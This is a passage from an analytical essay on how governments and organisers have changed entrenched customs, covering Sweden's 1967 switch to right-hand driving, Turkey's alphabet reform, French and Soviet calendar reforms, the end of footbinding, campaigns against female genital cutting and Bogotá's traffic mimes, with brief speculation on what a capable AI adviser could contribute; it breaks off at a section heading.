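All these people held an office or were already famous, so the studies cannot separate the effect of their ability from that of their position. Berry and Fowler compare presidents with other presidents and coaches with other coaches. Nobody has compared exceptionally able people who hold an office with equally able people who do not, which would test Patel's claim that power comes mainly from authority.

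The weak results for democracies are particularly hard to apply to AI because they have two possible explanations. If courts, parties and legislatures limit democratic leaders, they would also limit a leader advised by a highly capable AI. If elections just produce leaders of similar quality, an adviser far outside the human range of ability might make a difference that no president in the data could. Jones and Olken's finding about autocrats with political parties suggests the first explanation, but parties also choose leaders, so it doesn't rule out the second.

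An AI that gave economic advice to only one country would take too long to earn authority through its record. Given Easterly and Pennings's estimates, it would take about 47 years of that country's growth figures before the effect of luck shrank to half the size of the typical difference between leaders, and voters could not wait that long. A system that advised ten countries would gather the same amount of evidence in about five years, if the countries' luck were independent. No human leader can build a record that way, but ten governments would first have to take the AI's advice.

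The official in Acemoglu and Jackson's model succeeds in changing behaviour because her successors can all see what she did, and she is one of the people whose conduct matters to them. An AI used by a billion people is prominent, but most of its conversations are private, and its refusal to take bribes doesn't assure an official that the next official will refuse them too. The AI might do more good by making honest officials' conduct visible to their successors, so that ordinary people could have the influence that their model gives to prominent ones.

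The evidence from scientists' deaths also suggests a risk. If researchers or officials came to regard one AI system as the best judge in their field, they might stop trying approaches it rated poorly, even if it had no power to forbid them. The system's influence could outlast a star scientist's career, because a company can keep a popular system running for as long as people pay for it and train the next version to give much the same answers.

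## When did governments succeed in changing habits by decree?

Most rulers who want to change a habit announce a rule and punish people who break it, rather than relying on their own example. The habit may change within hours, or a powerful government may give up after years of trying. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in 1967 and Turkey replaced its alphabet in 1928, and both changes lasted. France introduced a ten-day week in 1793, and the Soviet Union abolished the common day of rest in 1929, but both countries later went back to resting on Sunday.

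To explain the difference, we need to know why each habit persisted, what the state could observe and punish, how people learned the date of the change, and who lost out from it.

### Driving on the right in Sweden

A driver who prefers the right still has to keep left while everyone else does. The side of the road is therefore a pure convention, and once everyone has switched, it takes very few police to keep them there. It is less clear that Swedes wanted to switch. In a referendum in October 1955, 82.9% voted to keep left and 15.5% to change, according to Kungl. Maj:t (1955), the government's report to parliament. The minister responsible considered this a clear verdict and declined to propose the change.

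The voters were probably not attached to driving on the left for its own sake. Popular Science describes a campaign that warned of wasted money and a bloodbath on the roads. The danger of keeping left was less obvious. Most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, because Swedes imported many cars and Swedish manufacturers had followed the international trend. So the driver sat beside the ditch and had a poor view of oncoming traffic when overtaking.

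In May 1963, Sweden's parliament approved the switch to driving on the right by almost six to one, without another referendum. The American traffic official David Baldwin described the preparations in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*. Workers put up new signs and covered them, and painted white road markings beside the old yellow ones. Drivers were told to follow the yellow lines until the day of the change and the white ones afterwards. When the planners tested people in a simulator, those who switched from the left to the right and back made more mistakes than those who stayed on the left, so the planners decided against training drivers on the right before the change.

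Sweden switched to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, and almost nobody in the country can have missed the date. BBC Worklife's *A ‘Thrilling’ Mission to Get the Swedish to Change Overnight* reports that the information campaign cost about 43 million kronor. Its logo appeared on buses and milk cartons, and a song telling Swedes to keep right reached number five in the charts. Sweden had one television channel and one radio channel, so people could assume that everyone else had heard the same announcements. This made the date common knowledge, which was important because switching sides is safe only if oncoming drivers switch too. At 4:50 that Sunday morning, the few vehicles on the road stopped, moved to the right and waited until five o'clock.

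The project cost 628 million kronor, about 5% more than the government had estimated two years earlier. More than half of that went on vehicles, mainly buses with doors on the wrong side. As Baldwin explains, a special vehicle tax of 20 to 75 kronor paid for almost everything, and owners paid directly only for new headlamps. No group lost enough to have much reason to fight the change. Delay had raised the cost, which was estimated at 16 million kronor in 1943 and 215 million in 1959.

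On the Monday after the change, Swedes had slightly fewer accidents than on a typical Monday, none of them fatal. Road deaths fell 18%, from 1,313 in 1965 to 1,077 in 1967, but BBC Worklife reports that they returned to their old level within another three years. The number of cars was rising quickly and deaths per car continued to fall, so this return doesn't by itself show that people drove carefully for a while, helped by lower speed limits, and then relaxed.

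Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, tried to separate the effect of the switch from these other changes. He chose a combination of European countries whose accident figures matched Sweden's after 1967, when they all drove on the right in cars with the steering wheel on the left, and compared Sweden with the same combination before 1967. He estimated that driving on the right reduced the risk of death, injury and accidents by about 30%, and that keeping left had caused over 4,000 deaths from 1953 to 1966. This assumes that the accident figures would also have matched before the switch if Sweden had already driven on the right, which is plausible but can't be checked directly.

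Nearly two months after Sweden switched to driving on the right, 57% of Swedes favoured the change and 20% opposed it. Baldwin suggests that those in favour may only have been accepting the inevitable. The new convention did not depend on public approval, because even drivers who still preferred the left had good reason to keep right once others did.

### A new alphabet in Turkey

Readers and writers also have to use the same script. Ottoman Turkish used the Arabic script, which represents Turkish vowels poorly, and intellectuals had proposed reforms since the middle of the nineteenth century. But anyone who switched to Latin letters on their own would have found few readers. Some people also defended the old script because it was the script of the Quran, or because they had spent years mastering it and stood to lose part of the value of their education.

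The council that designed Turkey's new alphabet wanted to introduce it over five to fifteen years, with schools and newspapers using both scripts at first. According to New Lines Magazine's *How Turkey Replaced the Ottoman Language*, Atatürk replied that it would happen in three months or not at all. He thought people given a long transition would not bother to learn the new letters. This is a reasonable worry about changing any convention, since a newspaper printed in both scripts lets each reader wait for others to switch.

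Atatürk announced the alphabet in August 1928 and then toured the country teaching it, which made his commitment hard to doubt. Officials took an examination in the new letters in October. Parliament passed the law on 1 November, and newspapers had to switch by 1 December. The state could easily check newspapers, shop signs, schoolbooks and official letters, but it could not check what people wrote for themselves.

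*Learning to Read (Again)* (Yılmaz, 2011) uses state archives and interviews with elderly Turks to study how people experienced the alphabet reform. Adults were supposed to attend new courses called Nation's Schools, but the authorities made only limited efforts to enforce this. People kept using the old script in private. Many writers drafted in it for years and had someone else transcribe their manuscripts for the printer. This did not threaten the reform, because private notes don't have to be in the same script that other people use.

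The change was much easier because so few people could read. *Language, Literacy, and the Millet Mektepleri or Nation's Schools* reports a literacy rate of 8.16% from the 1927 census, or 1.1 million readers in a population of about 13.6 million. Another figure from the same census is higher, at 10.5%, probably because it leaves out young children. Apart from these existing readers, nearly everyone who learned the new letters was learning to read for the first time and had no old habit to give up.

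In Kazakhstan, by contrast, nearly all adults can read. The country has been trying since 2017 to move from Cyrillic to Latin letters, but a writer for The New World who visited its two largest cities a few years later rarely saw a sign in the Latin script. Kazakhstan also chose a gradual timetable, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference is due to literacy.

In Turkey, literacy rose to about 20% by 1935. The army taught conscripts to read, and the share who could read when they finished their service rose from 17% in 1926 to 25% in 1931 and 75% in 1936. These lessons would have taught many people to read in any script, so the new alphabet probably does not explain the whole increase. Yılmaz cites an estimate that 34.3% of Ottomans over the age of ten could read in the mid-1890s, and attributes most of the later decline to disruption from wars. If that estimate is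 roughly right, the old script was not the main obstacle to literacy.

When Turkey changed its alphabet, people who already knew the old script lost the most at first. They could still read their own books, but not the newspaper until they learned the new letters. Later generations could not easily read what their grandparents had written. The state also replaced many Arabic and Persian words, and the linguist Geoffrey Lewis called the language reform "a catastrophic success" in a lecture that appears in Dublin Review of Books' *Modern Turkish*. Authorities later used the alphabet law against Kurdish speakers, whose language uses letters that the Turkish alphabet lacks. In 2005, twenty people were fined for holding up placards containing the letters Q and W.

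### Ten days to the week in France

The National Convention, the assembly that governed revolutionary France, adopted a new calendar in October 1793. Each of its twelve months had three ten-day weeks, and five or six extra days completed the year. The tenth day of each week, the *décadi*, replaced Sunday as the day of rest. The reformers liked decimal numbers, but they also wanted to weaken the Catholic Church. Henri Grégoire, a bishop in the Convention, recalled that Charles-Gilbert Romme, who led the work, had told him the purpose was to abolish Sunday.

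None of the usual four causes of persistence explains very well why people kept Sunday as their day of rest. Resting on the same day as relatives and customers is partly a convention, and going to Mass was a social norm in many villages. But there is little sign that most French people privately wanted a different day and were only waiting for others to switch. The new ten-day week also gave them less rest. A year has 52 Sundays but only 36 *décadis*, so even with five extra days at year's end, a worker lost eleven days of rest, besides the old saints' days.

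The state could check the date on a contract, whether a shop was open and when a town held its market, but it could not easily stop people from praying at home. After several years of uneven enforcement, the government passed stricter laws in 1798, which required shops to close and weddings to be held on the *décadi*. Local officials had to enforce these rules among neighbours who preferred Sunday, and many of the officials preferred it too. In some villages that had lost their priest, ordinary people led the Sunday service.

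Everyone knew the official date of the change, since almanacs printed the two calendars side by side. But people could not expect everyone else to follow the new one. The Church and the rest of Europe still used the old week, and villagers could keep track of seven days without the government's help. A shopkeeper who obeyed the law had to close on the *décadi*, and his customers might stay at home on Sunday as well.

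Napoleon Bonaparte cared more about peace with the Church than about keeping the Revolution's ten-day week. From 1800, only officials had to observe the *décadi*, the day of rest in that week. In 1802, after an agreement with the pope, he moved officials' day off to Sunday. The Gregorian calendar returned on 1 January 1806.

The revolutionaries' metric system also met resistance, and Napoleon allowed some traditional measures again in 1812. But France made metric units compulsory from 1840, and most of the world has since adopted them. The old measures had caused trouble for merchants because they varied from town to town, whereas the seven-day week was already the same everywhere.

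### A Soviet week without a common day off

In 1929, the Soviet government wanted more output from its existing factories, and the economist Yuri Larin proposed running them continuously. Under the system that began that year, each worker worked for four days and rested on the fifth. Different groups rested on different days, so about four fifths of the workers would be present on any given day. Machines could run on 360 days a year rather than about 300, stopping only for five national holidays. The system also made it hard to attend church on Sunday, which suited the government.

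Soviet workers got more rest, with 72 days off a year instead of 52 Sundays. The French week had given workers less, so a loss of rest cannot explain both failures. The trouble in the Soviet Union was that people rested at different times, and workers complained in the newspapers that a holiday spent alone was no holiday. With workers assigned at random to five groups, each with a different day off, a husband and wife had a one in five chance of sharing theirs, and four friends had a one in 125 chance.

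Managers could have put married couples in the same group, but the wife might also want to see her sister, whose husband had friends at another factory. These links soon take in most of the town, so everyone can rest with the people they care about only if they all have the same day off. The French reformers had tried to replace one common day off with another, but the Soviet reform removed it and so brought back a coordination problem that Sunday had solved for centuries.

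The state employed most people in the cities and could easily see who was at work, so enforcement was not the main difficulty. It moved most industrial workers to the new week within about a year. But the condition of the machines worsened. Several workers now shared each one in rotation, so nobody felt responsible for it, and there was no regular idle day for repairs. If a machine's average daily output fell by more than one sixth, 360 days of work would produce less than 300 had before.

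Factories adopted the system at different times, and the ordinary calendar kept its seven-day week. Collective farms were outside the reform, so the cities and the countryside no longer followed the same week. In June 1931, Stalin complained about the lack of personal responsibility in factories, and in December the government introduced a six-day week in which most people rested on the same day. In 1940, it restored the seven-day week, with Sunday off. By then it wanted longer working hours, so the return to Sunday was not simply a concession to families.

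### When neighbours do not report

A government usually needs the public's help to enforce a law. In a 2014 survey of fraud cases, tips led to 42.2% of initial detections, while the police accounted for 2.2%. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017) modelled this dependence in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*. Their model helps explain why the French government had so much trouble with Sunday, and why a strict law can sometimes achieve less than a mild one.

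In their model, people differ in how much they prefer to do something, such as hide income from the tax office. Each person chooses a level of that behaviour and then deals with a partner drawn at random. Both are worse off if their levels differ widely, because it is awkward to conceal a sale that the other firm declares. The law sets a maximum level. Someone who obeys it can report a partner who does not, but someone who breaks it stays silent, since an investigation would expose them too.

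If the authorities detect a share *g* of breaches themselves, and a share *s* of firms obey the law and report offenders, a firm that breaks the law is caught with probability *g* + (1 − *g*)*s*. If *g* is 5%, the fine is 100, and breaking the law is worth 40 to a firm, breaking it pays only when fewer than about 37% of firms obey, because above that level offenders are too likely to be reported. Below that level, each new offender makes it safer for others to offend.

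Suppose 70% of firms hide no more than half of their income, but only 20% hide no more than a tenth. If a mild law forbids hiding more than half, 70% of firms already comply. An offender's chance of getting caught is 71.5%, so the expected fine is 71.5 and the remaining firms do better to obey. If a strict law forbids hiding more than a tenth, only 20% already comply. The expected fine is then 24, well below the gain of 40, so the offenders keep breaking the law. Even the firms that hide more than half of their income, which would have obeyed the mild law, have no reason to change.

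After the mild law has worked, the state can lower the limit again, as long as at least 37% of firms already meet each new limit. Acemoglu and Jackson prove a similar result for a society whose members care strongly about matching the previous generation and whose government detects few breaches by itself. If the government suddenly imposes a strict law, everyone in the first generation breaks it. Older people could report them, but would then have to deal with partners whose conduct differed sharply from their own, so they keep quiet. If the government approaches the same limit in small steps, everyone obeys at every step.

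A heavier fine can also make the strict law work. With a fine of 200, the expected penalty in the example would be 48, which is more than the gain. A stricter law can instead increase the share of people who obey if people suffer badly from their partner's conduct. For instance, an employee in a dangerous workshop may obey the safety rules so that she can report her employer.

The evidence for the model is mostly examples that fit it. In their VoxEU summary, the two economists cite duelling, which France outlawed in 1626. Two kings tried hard to enforce the ban, even executing officers, yet by one estimate French officers fought more than 10,000 duels in the last thirty years of Louis XIV's reign. Participants and witnesses would not inform on people for following a code of honour they shared. Smoking bans, by contrast, began in places such as restaurants and cinemas and spread to offices,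 and opinion changed along with them. Their paper also mentions American civil rights laws, which conflicted sharply with Southern norms but, with federal enforcement, still changed those norms. A government with enough power and persistence may therefore not need to wait for its citizens' help.

Gradual change suits some habits better than others. When a behaviour comes in degrees, as tax evasion does, a state can lower the level it permits a little each year, and these small steps keep enough people on the law's side to enforce it. But when people have to choose between incompatible conventions, such as driving on the left or the right, a long overlap leaves them unsure which to use. For this reason, Atatürk may well have been right to reject his council's recommendation to change the alphabet gradually.

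### What separated the lasting reforms

| | Sweden, 1967 | Turkey, 1928 | France, 1793 | Soviet Union, 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the old habit persisted | Drivers had to match one another | Readers and writers had to match; some people also had religious or personal reasons | Most people seem to have wanted Sunday | People wanted to rest together |
| What the state could observe | Every moving vehicle | Print, signs, schools and offices, but few private notes | Shops, markets and documents, but little private worship | Attendance at work |
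| How people knew the date | Years of notice and a national campaign | Atatürk's tour and a press deadline | Laws and almanacs, while the old week continued | Orders from each workplace |
| Who lost | Vehicle owners, a little each | Readers of the old script, and later Kurdish speakers | Believers, and workers who lost days of rest | Families, and factories with neglected machines |
| What happened | The change lasted | The change lasted | Sunday returned officially in 1802 | A common day off returned in 1931, and Sunday in 1940 |

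Decrees seem to work best when everyone needs to do what everyone else does and violations are easy to see. If the state can get nearly everybody to switch at once, people then comply mostly because they need to match each other. In France, this need worked against the government, because too many of the people a villager had to coordinate with still observed Sunday.

A decree can fail even when breaches are easy to see. The Soviet government could see who came to work and could make people work on Sundays, but it could not make a day off alone as good as one with the family. The two failed reforms took away something people valued without adequately replacing it. Sweden's reform took away almost nothing, though people had to relearn a habit, and most Turks had no reading habit to relearn.

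Four cases chosen for contrast cannot establish this pattern. They differ in wealth, religion, type of government and length of preparation, so several other explanations fit them equally well. Countries that changed which side of the road they drive on offer a slightly larger sample. Baldwin lists seven that switched before Sweden, from Canada in 1922 to Ethiopia in 1964, and Popular Science adds Samoa, which moved to the left in 2009 despite widespread protests. None has switched back. But such a list leaves out governments that considered a change and backed down, as Sweden's did in 1955.

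### What a better planner could have known

When Swedes voted in 1955 to keep driving on the left, nobody could tell them how many extra deaths this would cause. If Roesel is right, it caused nearly 290 a year, or about 3,400 over the twelve years between the referendum and the switch. A planner who had worked this out in time might have changed the result, or at least persuaded parliament to act sooner. But voters had also heard that switching sides would cause many deaths, and they would have had to decide which forecast to trust.

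Sweden's planners discovered by experiment that rehearsing would do harm, which few people would have guessed. A more capable planner might have found many such facts, and found them faster. The Swedish planners were worse at predicting how the whole country would behave. Some experts expected accidents to jump at once and then slowly decline, and others expected them to start at a moderate level and rise before falling back. In the first two months, total accidents stayed near the average and fatal ones fell well below it.

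Lack of knowledge was only part of the French reformers' difficulty. They could work out that their calendar reduced the number of regular rest days from 52 a year to 36, and they knew that Catholics were attached to Sunday, because they wanted to break that attachment. A cleverer adviser could have designed a calendar with regular months and a seven-day week, which would probably have been more popular, but Romme would have rejected it if his purpose was to abolish Sunday.

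Better planning might have helped more with the Soviet reform. A simple calculation would have shown how seldom friends would share a day off, and a trial in a few factories would probably have revealed the problem with the machines. A good planner might have suggested extra shifts on six days, with the seventh left for repairs and families. But the planner would still have needed managers to report problems honestly, and in Stalin's Soviet Union a manager who said the new week was failing took a serious personal risk.

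## How have customs changed without commands?

China's Manchu rulers banned footbinding in 1665 and threatened severe penalties, but Chinese families continued it. An edict of 1847 also failed. The almost thousand-year-old custom died out within about a generation in the early twentieth century. A new republican government banned it in 1912, but many families in the large cities had already given it up.

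Footbinding usually began when a girl was between five and eight. Her mother bent the four smaller toes under the sole and bandaged the foot so tightly that it ended up about four inches long. The pain lasted for years, and perhaps one girl in ten died. Many survivors could barely leave the house as adults.

### A pledge for daughters and sons

In the 1860s a missionary reported that some Chinese thought footbinding useless but felt they had to conform so that their daughters could marry properly. The political scientist Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, bases his explanation of the custom on this need to conform. Families looking for a bride took bound feet as a sign that she would be chaste and faithful, so a girl with natural feet had poor prospects. He concludes that footbinding was a convention that no family could abandon alone, although nearly all would have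 been better off without it.

Suppose a good marriage is worth 10 to a girl's family, and the pain and disability of bound feet subtract 4. If all other families insist on bound feet, a family that binds its daughter's feet gets 6, and a family that does not gets 0 because it cannot find her a husband.

In 1874 missionaries founded a society to help their Chinese converts abandon footbinding. Members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The missionaries modelled this pledge on the one American campaigners took to give up alcohol.

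The pledge had to cover both daughters and sons. If members had promised only not to bind their daughters' feet, the girls would still have needed husbands from families that wanted bound feet, while the members' sons married other people's daughters. If they had promised only that their sons would not marry women with bound feet, the sons would have found hardly any brides. The two promises together created a small marriage market among members. In the example, joining is worthwhile once the association is large enough to give a daughter more than a 60% chance of a good marriage.

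The reformers also explained the harm that binding did and pointed out that the rest of the world managed without it. If such a campaign persuades parents to count the loss from binding as 6 instead of 4, binding is worth only 4 to them, and they will give it up for a 40% chance of marriage without it, so a smaller association is enough. Each new member adds possible husbands and wives for the other members' children, which gives members a reason to recruit. In Mackie's model, an association can benefit its own members well before the tipping point at which outsiders follow without signing anything.

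His main evidence is the speed of the change. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must describe successive groups of girls, since many older women still had bound feet. We would expect a convention to end suddenly, but other causes can act quickly too. The largest Chinese association had 300,000 members in a country of about 400 million people, so most of the families that stopped cannot have signed its pledge.

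### Cheap thread

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates give a different explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). Girls in Chinese villages spun thread, wove cloth and made other goods at home, and bound feet kept them sitting at this work. When factories began to sell thread and cloth more cheaply than a family could make them, the work lost its value, so parents had one less reason to bind their daughters' feet.

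*Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) draws on interviews with more than 7,000 elderly women from inland China. Among otherwise similar women, those who had made goods for sale as girls had about 1.6 times the odds of having had bound feet. The link was firm in Sichuan but less certain in the other eleven provinces. Whether a woman had heard of a ban when she was a girl made no difference. Some women recalled that families had undone the bandages to avoid a fine and put them back when the danger passed.

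Footbinding also ended at different times in different counties, which Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips attribute to the arrival of railways and better roads that carried factory goods. In some markets, raw cotton came to cost more than the thread a girl could spin from it. If this explanation is right, much of the change needed no organiser, because it was an unintended effect of mill owners selling thread.

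Earlier research on the same interviews challenges Mackie more directly. For most women in the early twentieth century, bound feet did not significantly affect their chances of marrying or of marrying into a better-off family, yet women still believed they did. This mistaken belief may have kept the custom going, and accurate figures might have ended it sooner. It is also possible that bound feet had once helped girls marry but no longer did by the time these women were young.

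We cannot tell from the interviews what happened in the coastal cities, where the custom ended decades earlier. Reformers were active there, but mills opened in the same years, and nobody surveyed the families. The interviewers also asked about government bans, which differ from pledges. But Gates told Mackie that the women she interviewed hardly ever remembered hearing propaganda against footbinding. He replied that the associations could have influenced villagers indirectly, through the example of the elite. It may well be that pledges helped end footbinding among educated city families and cheap thread helped end it in the villages.

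### Public declarations in Senegal

Mackie hoped that pledges would also help end female genital cutting, which means removing or injuring part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. In the most severe form, infibulation, the cutter closes the wound, leaving only a small opening. Cutting has no known health benefits and can cause lifelong pain, infertility and death in childbirth. In many places families have regarded it as necessary for marriage.

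A small survey of Somali university students in 1980 suggested that some people felt trapped by the custom of female genital cutting. About 60% of the women and 58% of the men thought it should end, but 66% of the women and half of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. Other people did not realise that its effects were abnormal. Women in Sudan told a researcher that they urinated normally, but when she asked how long it took, they said about fifteen minutes.

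The organisation Tostan has run village classes in Senegal since the 1990s on subjects such as health, hygiene, problem solving and human rights. In the version researchers studied most closely, about thirty women and a few men from each village met three times a week for six months. Many villages then sent representatives to a festival to declare publicly that they would give up cutting. About 300 villages joined one such declaration in 2002. Mackie later wrote that Senegalese villagers had reinvented the Chinese pledge without knowing of his article. UNICEF's *Évaluation à long terme du programme de Tostan au Sénégal* (2008), however, traces the idea to Tostan, which suggested it to a class of women in the village of Malicounda.

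One evaluation compared twenty villages that had the classes with twenty similar villages that did not. Ball reports in *Prevalence of Female Genital Cutting Declines in Senegalese Villages Following Educational Program* that approval of cutting among women fell from 72% to 16% for those who took the classes, and to 28% for other women in the same villages. In the comparison villages it fell from 89% to 60%. The share of participants' daughters aged 5 to 10 who were uncut rose from 21% to 49% in about two years, with no such change in the comparison villages.

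This last rise is too large to be explained by a drop in cutting alone. Girls aged 5 to 10 at the end had been about 3 to 8 at the start, when 68% of girls under 5 and only 21% of those aged 5 to 10 were uncut. Even if the villages had stopped completely on the first day, the share uncut would have reached only about 37%, assuming about the same number of girls at each year of age. Part of the rise therefore probably reflects which mothers took the classes and stayed in the study, or what they were willing to report after six months of lessons against cutting.

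UNICEF's evaluation looked at villages at least five years after their declarations.

| Villages | Women aged 20–29 who were cut | Girls aged 0–9 who were cut |
|---|---|---|
| Tostan classes and a declaration | 65% | 15% |
| A declaration only | 74% | 8% |
| Neither | 86% | 47% |

Cutting declined everywhere, but much more in the villages that had made declarations. Some girls in all three groups were still young enough to be cut later. The figure for villages with only a declaration rests on 95 girls, and nearly all of these villages took Tostan's classes later, so it is weak evidence of what a declaration can do alone. The villages with classes also started from a lower rate, and they had chosen to take part. UNICEF notes that those most attached to cutting may have stayed away, because some people believed they had to give it up to get the programme.

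Together, the evaluations suggest that Tostan probably sped up the decline, but the size of its effect is uncertain. They also cannot show that it worked in the way Mackie's theory describes, since the classes may have changed what parents wanted for their daughters regardless of what their neighbours did.

### A test in Sudan

If cutting is a convention, either all families should end up doing it or none should. In a simple model, families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. Let *b* be the value of a marriage, *c* what a family loses by cutting, and *x* the share of families that cut. On average, cutting is worth *xb* − *c* and not cutting is worth (1 − *x*)*b*. The two are equal when *x* = (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*), which is 60% if *b* is 10 and *c* is 2. Above 60%, families take up cutting until all of them do it, and below 60%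 they give it up until none do.

If we lined up many communities from the lowest rate of cutting to the highest, we should therefore find one cluster near zero, another near 100%, and a jump between them. In 2015 Efferson, Vogt and colleagues looked for this jump in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*. Parents may lie about cutting, so the researchers looked for traces of henna instead. Families there usually cut girls before they start school, and put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut. The traces stay on the toenails for weeks, so photographers photographed the feet of girls who were starting school. Doctors also asked each girl, during a routine examination, whether she had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

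The study found no jump in the rates of cutting between communities. One community had a rate of 100%, and the rates in the others, ordered from lowest to highest, rose smoothly through the middle of the range. Families that cut their daughters often lived next door to families that did not.

The researchers gave 2,260 adults a computer test that measures whether they associate cut or uncut girls with pleasant words, and the scores formed a single peak. If each community had contained two separate marriage markets with opposite customs, as a defender of the convention theory could argue, the scores should have formed two. Efferson and colleagues reject the simple version of the theory, in which a whole community keeps cutting but would stop if enough families stopped together. They do not conclude that marriage prospects are irrelevant, since every community had some families who said they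 would refuse a match over cutting.

The distinction matters because aid agencies spend millions of dollars a year on programmes that rely on this explanation. If parents are waiting for others to stop cutting, a public declaration can free them to stop too. If they think their religion requires cutting, they will continue even when most of their neighbours have stopped, and the money spent on the declaration will be wasted. In a University of Zurich news release, Vogt warned that declarations may simply attract families who were already inclined to stop. However, the Sudanese study did not test any programme, and customs in Gezira may differ from those in Senegal.

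### Mixed villages and partial steps

Later work suggests that neighbours can influence one another without forming an all-or-nothing convention. In *Persistent norms and tipping points*, Novak used data on 7,500 women in Burkina Faso to argue that families have different thresholds, like the people in Granovetter's crowd. A village can then settle at an intermediate rate.

Suppose that of 100 families in a village, 40 have stopped cutting, 20 will stop once half the village has, and 40 cut for religious reasons. If the first 40 publicly declare that they have stopped, nobody follows, because the 20 are waiting for 50. Now suppose a programme can persuade ten more families. If it persuades ten of the 20, the other ten follow and 60 families have stopped. If it persuades ten of the religious families instead, all 20 follow and 70 have stopped. *Social norm change* (Andrighetto, Gavrilets and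 colleagues, 2024) describes models with a similar result, in which targeting the people most likely to change may do the least good. The religious families would be harder to persuade, so an organiser has to know both the families' thresholds and how hard each family is to persuade.

*Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* (Myers, Gurmu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 6.3% of 5,163 adults in a rural part of the country wanted cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law, and only 0.5% thought their neighbours would approve of it. This does not look like a custom that everyone follows because everyone else does. But people were more likely to favour cutting if those they chatted with, respected or borrowed money from favoured it too. Cutting is illegal in Ethiopia, so some people probably hid their views. Researchers who asked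 indirectly in 2016 estimated support in the same population at 22%.

Unlike the choice of which side of the road to drive on, cutting also comes in degrees. Around 1969, apparently without any campaign, families in one village in northern Sudan moved from infibulation to a less severe form. An anthropologist could see the change in the local marriage market, where some women with infibulation had remained unmarried while their younger sisters and cousins, who had the milder form, had found husbands. A milder form does less harm and may prepare families to stop altogether, but it may also become the new convention and last for generations.

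Other partial changes do not help girls. Diop, Faye and colleagues (2004), in *The Tostan program*, found that in the Senegalese villages, families who still cut their daughters were doing it at a younger age than before, perhaps to avoid notice. An organiser who counted only public ceremonies could mistake this for progress.

A campaign to change a custom can draw on disagreements that families already have. In *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr report an experiment in 122 communities that used four films about a Sudanese family. In the most effective version, relatives argued about health, religion and femininity as well as marriage. A week later, attitudes to uncut girls had improved by about 0.11 points more, on a scale from −2 to 2, than in communities that saw a film without these arguments. This is a small change, and the experiment did not measure whether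 fewer girls were cut.

### Mimes in Bogotá

Antanas Mockus, a mathematician and philosopher, was mayor of Bogotá, Colombia, from 1995 to 1997 and from 2001 to 2003. The city had deadly traffic and traffic police known for taking bribes. Mockus thought that people might fear ridicule more than a fine, so he sent twenty mimes into the streets, with no power to fine anyone. They imitated pedestrians who crossed carelessly and silently reproached drivers who stopped on the crossings. The public liked them, and the city trained about 400 more.

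The city also handed out 350,000 cards with a thumbs-up on one side and a thumbs-down on the other, which people could show to other road users. Traffic is partly a collective action problem, because a driver who blocks a crossing saves time even if everyone else behaves well. Disapproval can offset that gain if somebody expresses it, but shouting at a stranger in a violent city was dangerous. A card made disapproval easier and probably safer to express. The mimes also drew a crowd, so each bystander could see that others found the driver ridiculous too.

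Traffic deaths in Bogotá fell from about 1,300 a year in the mid-1990s to about 600 in 2003, but the mimes were not the only possible cause. Mockus also made bars close at one in the morning and replaced the old traffic police. Between Mockus's two terms, Mayor Enrique Peñalosa built pavements and cycle paths and began a new bus system. Traffic deaths also fell in the rest of Colombia, though by less. No similar city made all the other changes without the mimes, so we cannot separate their effect.

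The water campaign provides better evidence, because its results came quickly. In 1997 part of a supply tunnel collapsed and the city faced a severe shortage. Officials first warned people that the water might run out, and consumption rose, apparently because households stored water while they could. The city then switched to publishing daily consumption figures, and Mockus appeared on television in the shower, turning off the tap while he soaped himself. Within about two months people were using 14% less water.

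The first message gave each household a reason to take more water before others did, while the daily figures let people see that others were saving. Consumption eventually fell by about 40%, but financial incentives and higher water prices probably explain much of the later decline. Even the first 14% drop came during an emergency, when people had an obvious reason to cooperate and expected the sacrifice to be temporary.

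### What the organisers supplied

None of these organisers relied mainly on commands, but Mockus held public office, so he could put mimes on the city's payroll and get on television whenever he liked. A private citizen with the same ideas would have achieved much less, so his success partly supports Fukuyama's view that authority matters.

Diagnosis is the part of the work that depends most on intelligence. Bogotá's officials had to understand why their warning had failed, and the researchers in Sudan had to think of using henna in their test. A highly capable AI could probably devise many such tests and compare explanations that human organisers would not have time to check. It might have told Tostan which villages were waiting for their neighbours and which had religious reasons. But the Sudanese study also needed doctors, photographers and access to schools. An AI without these would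 have had to rely on what parents chose to say.

Visible commitment takes less intelligence. The Chinese reformers borrowed their pledge from a campaign against alcohol, and anyone can understand how it works. It was valuable because the people who signed had sons and daughters to marry. An AI has no children to marry off, so its promise would be useless to a worried parent. But it could help families find one another and draft pledges that take effect only when enough families have signed.

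Local trust is the hardest of these to supply from outside. Tostan chose its teachers from the communities themselves and taught in local languages. Even so, the Pulaar, one of the two main ethnic groups in its programme, seemed less willing than the other to give up cutting. Diop and colleagues suggest this may be because a Pulaar religious leader opposed the change. Trust can also fade. Years later, some women in the first villages to make declarations felt they had given up an old custom and received little in return, while Tostan had invested more in other villages. A capable adviser might have predicted this resentment, but preventing it would have required money and continued visits. An AI could have identified the religious leader as the person whose opinion mattered most, but somebody he respected would still have had to talk to him.

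## How many people must change first, and could machines take their place?

Even the largest Chinese association against footbinding enrolled fewer than one in a thousand of the country's people. That may have been enough in towns where many members lived, but we can't tell from this case how large a committed minority (a group that keeps to a new behaviour whatever others do) must be to bring about such a change. Finding out requires staging the same change many times with minorities of different sizes, which researchers have done in laboratory games, first with people and more recently with AI systems.

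### A quarter of the group

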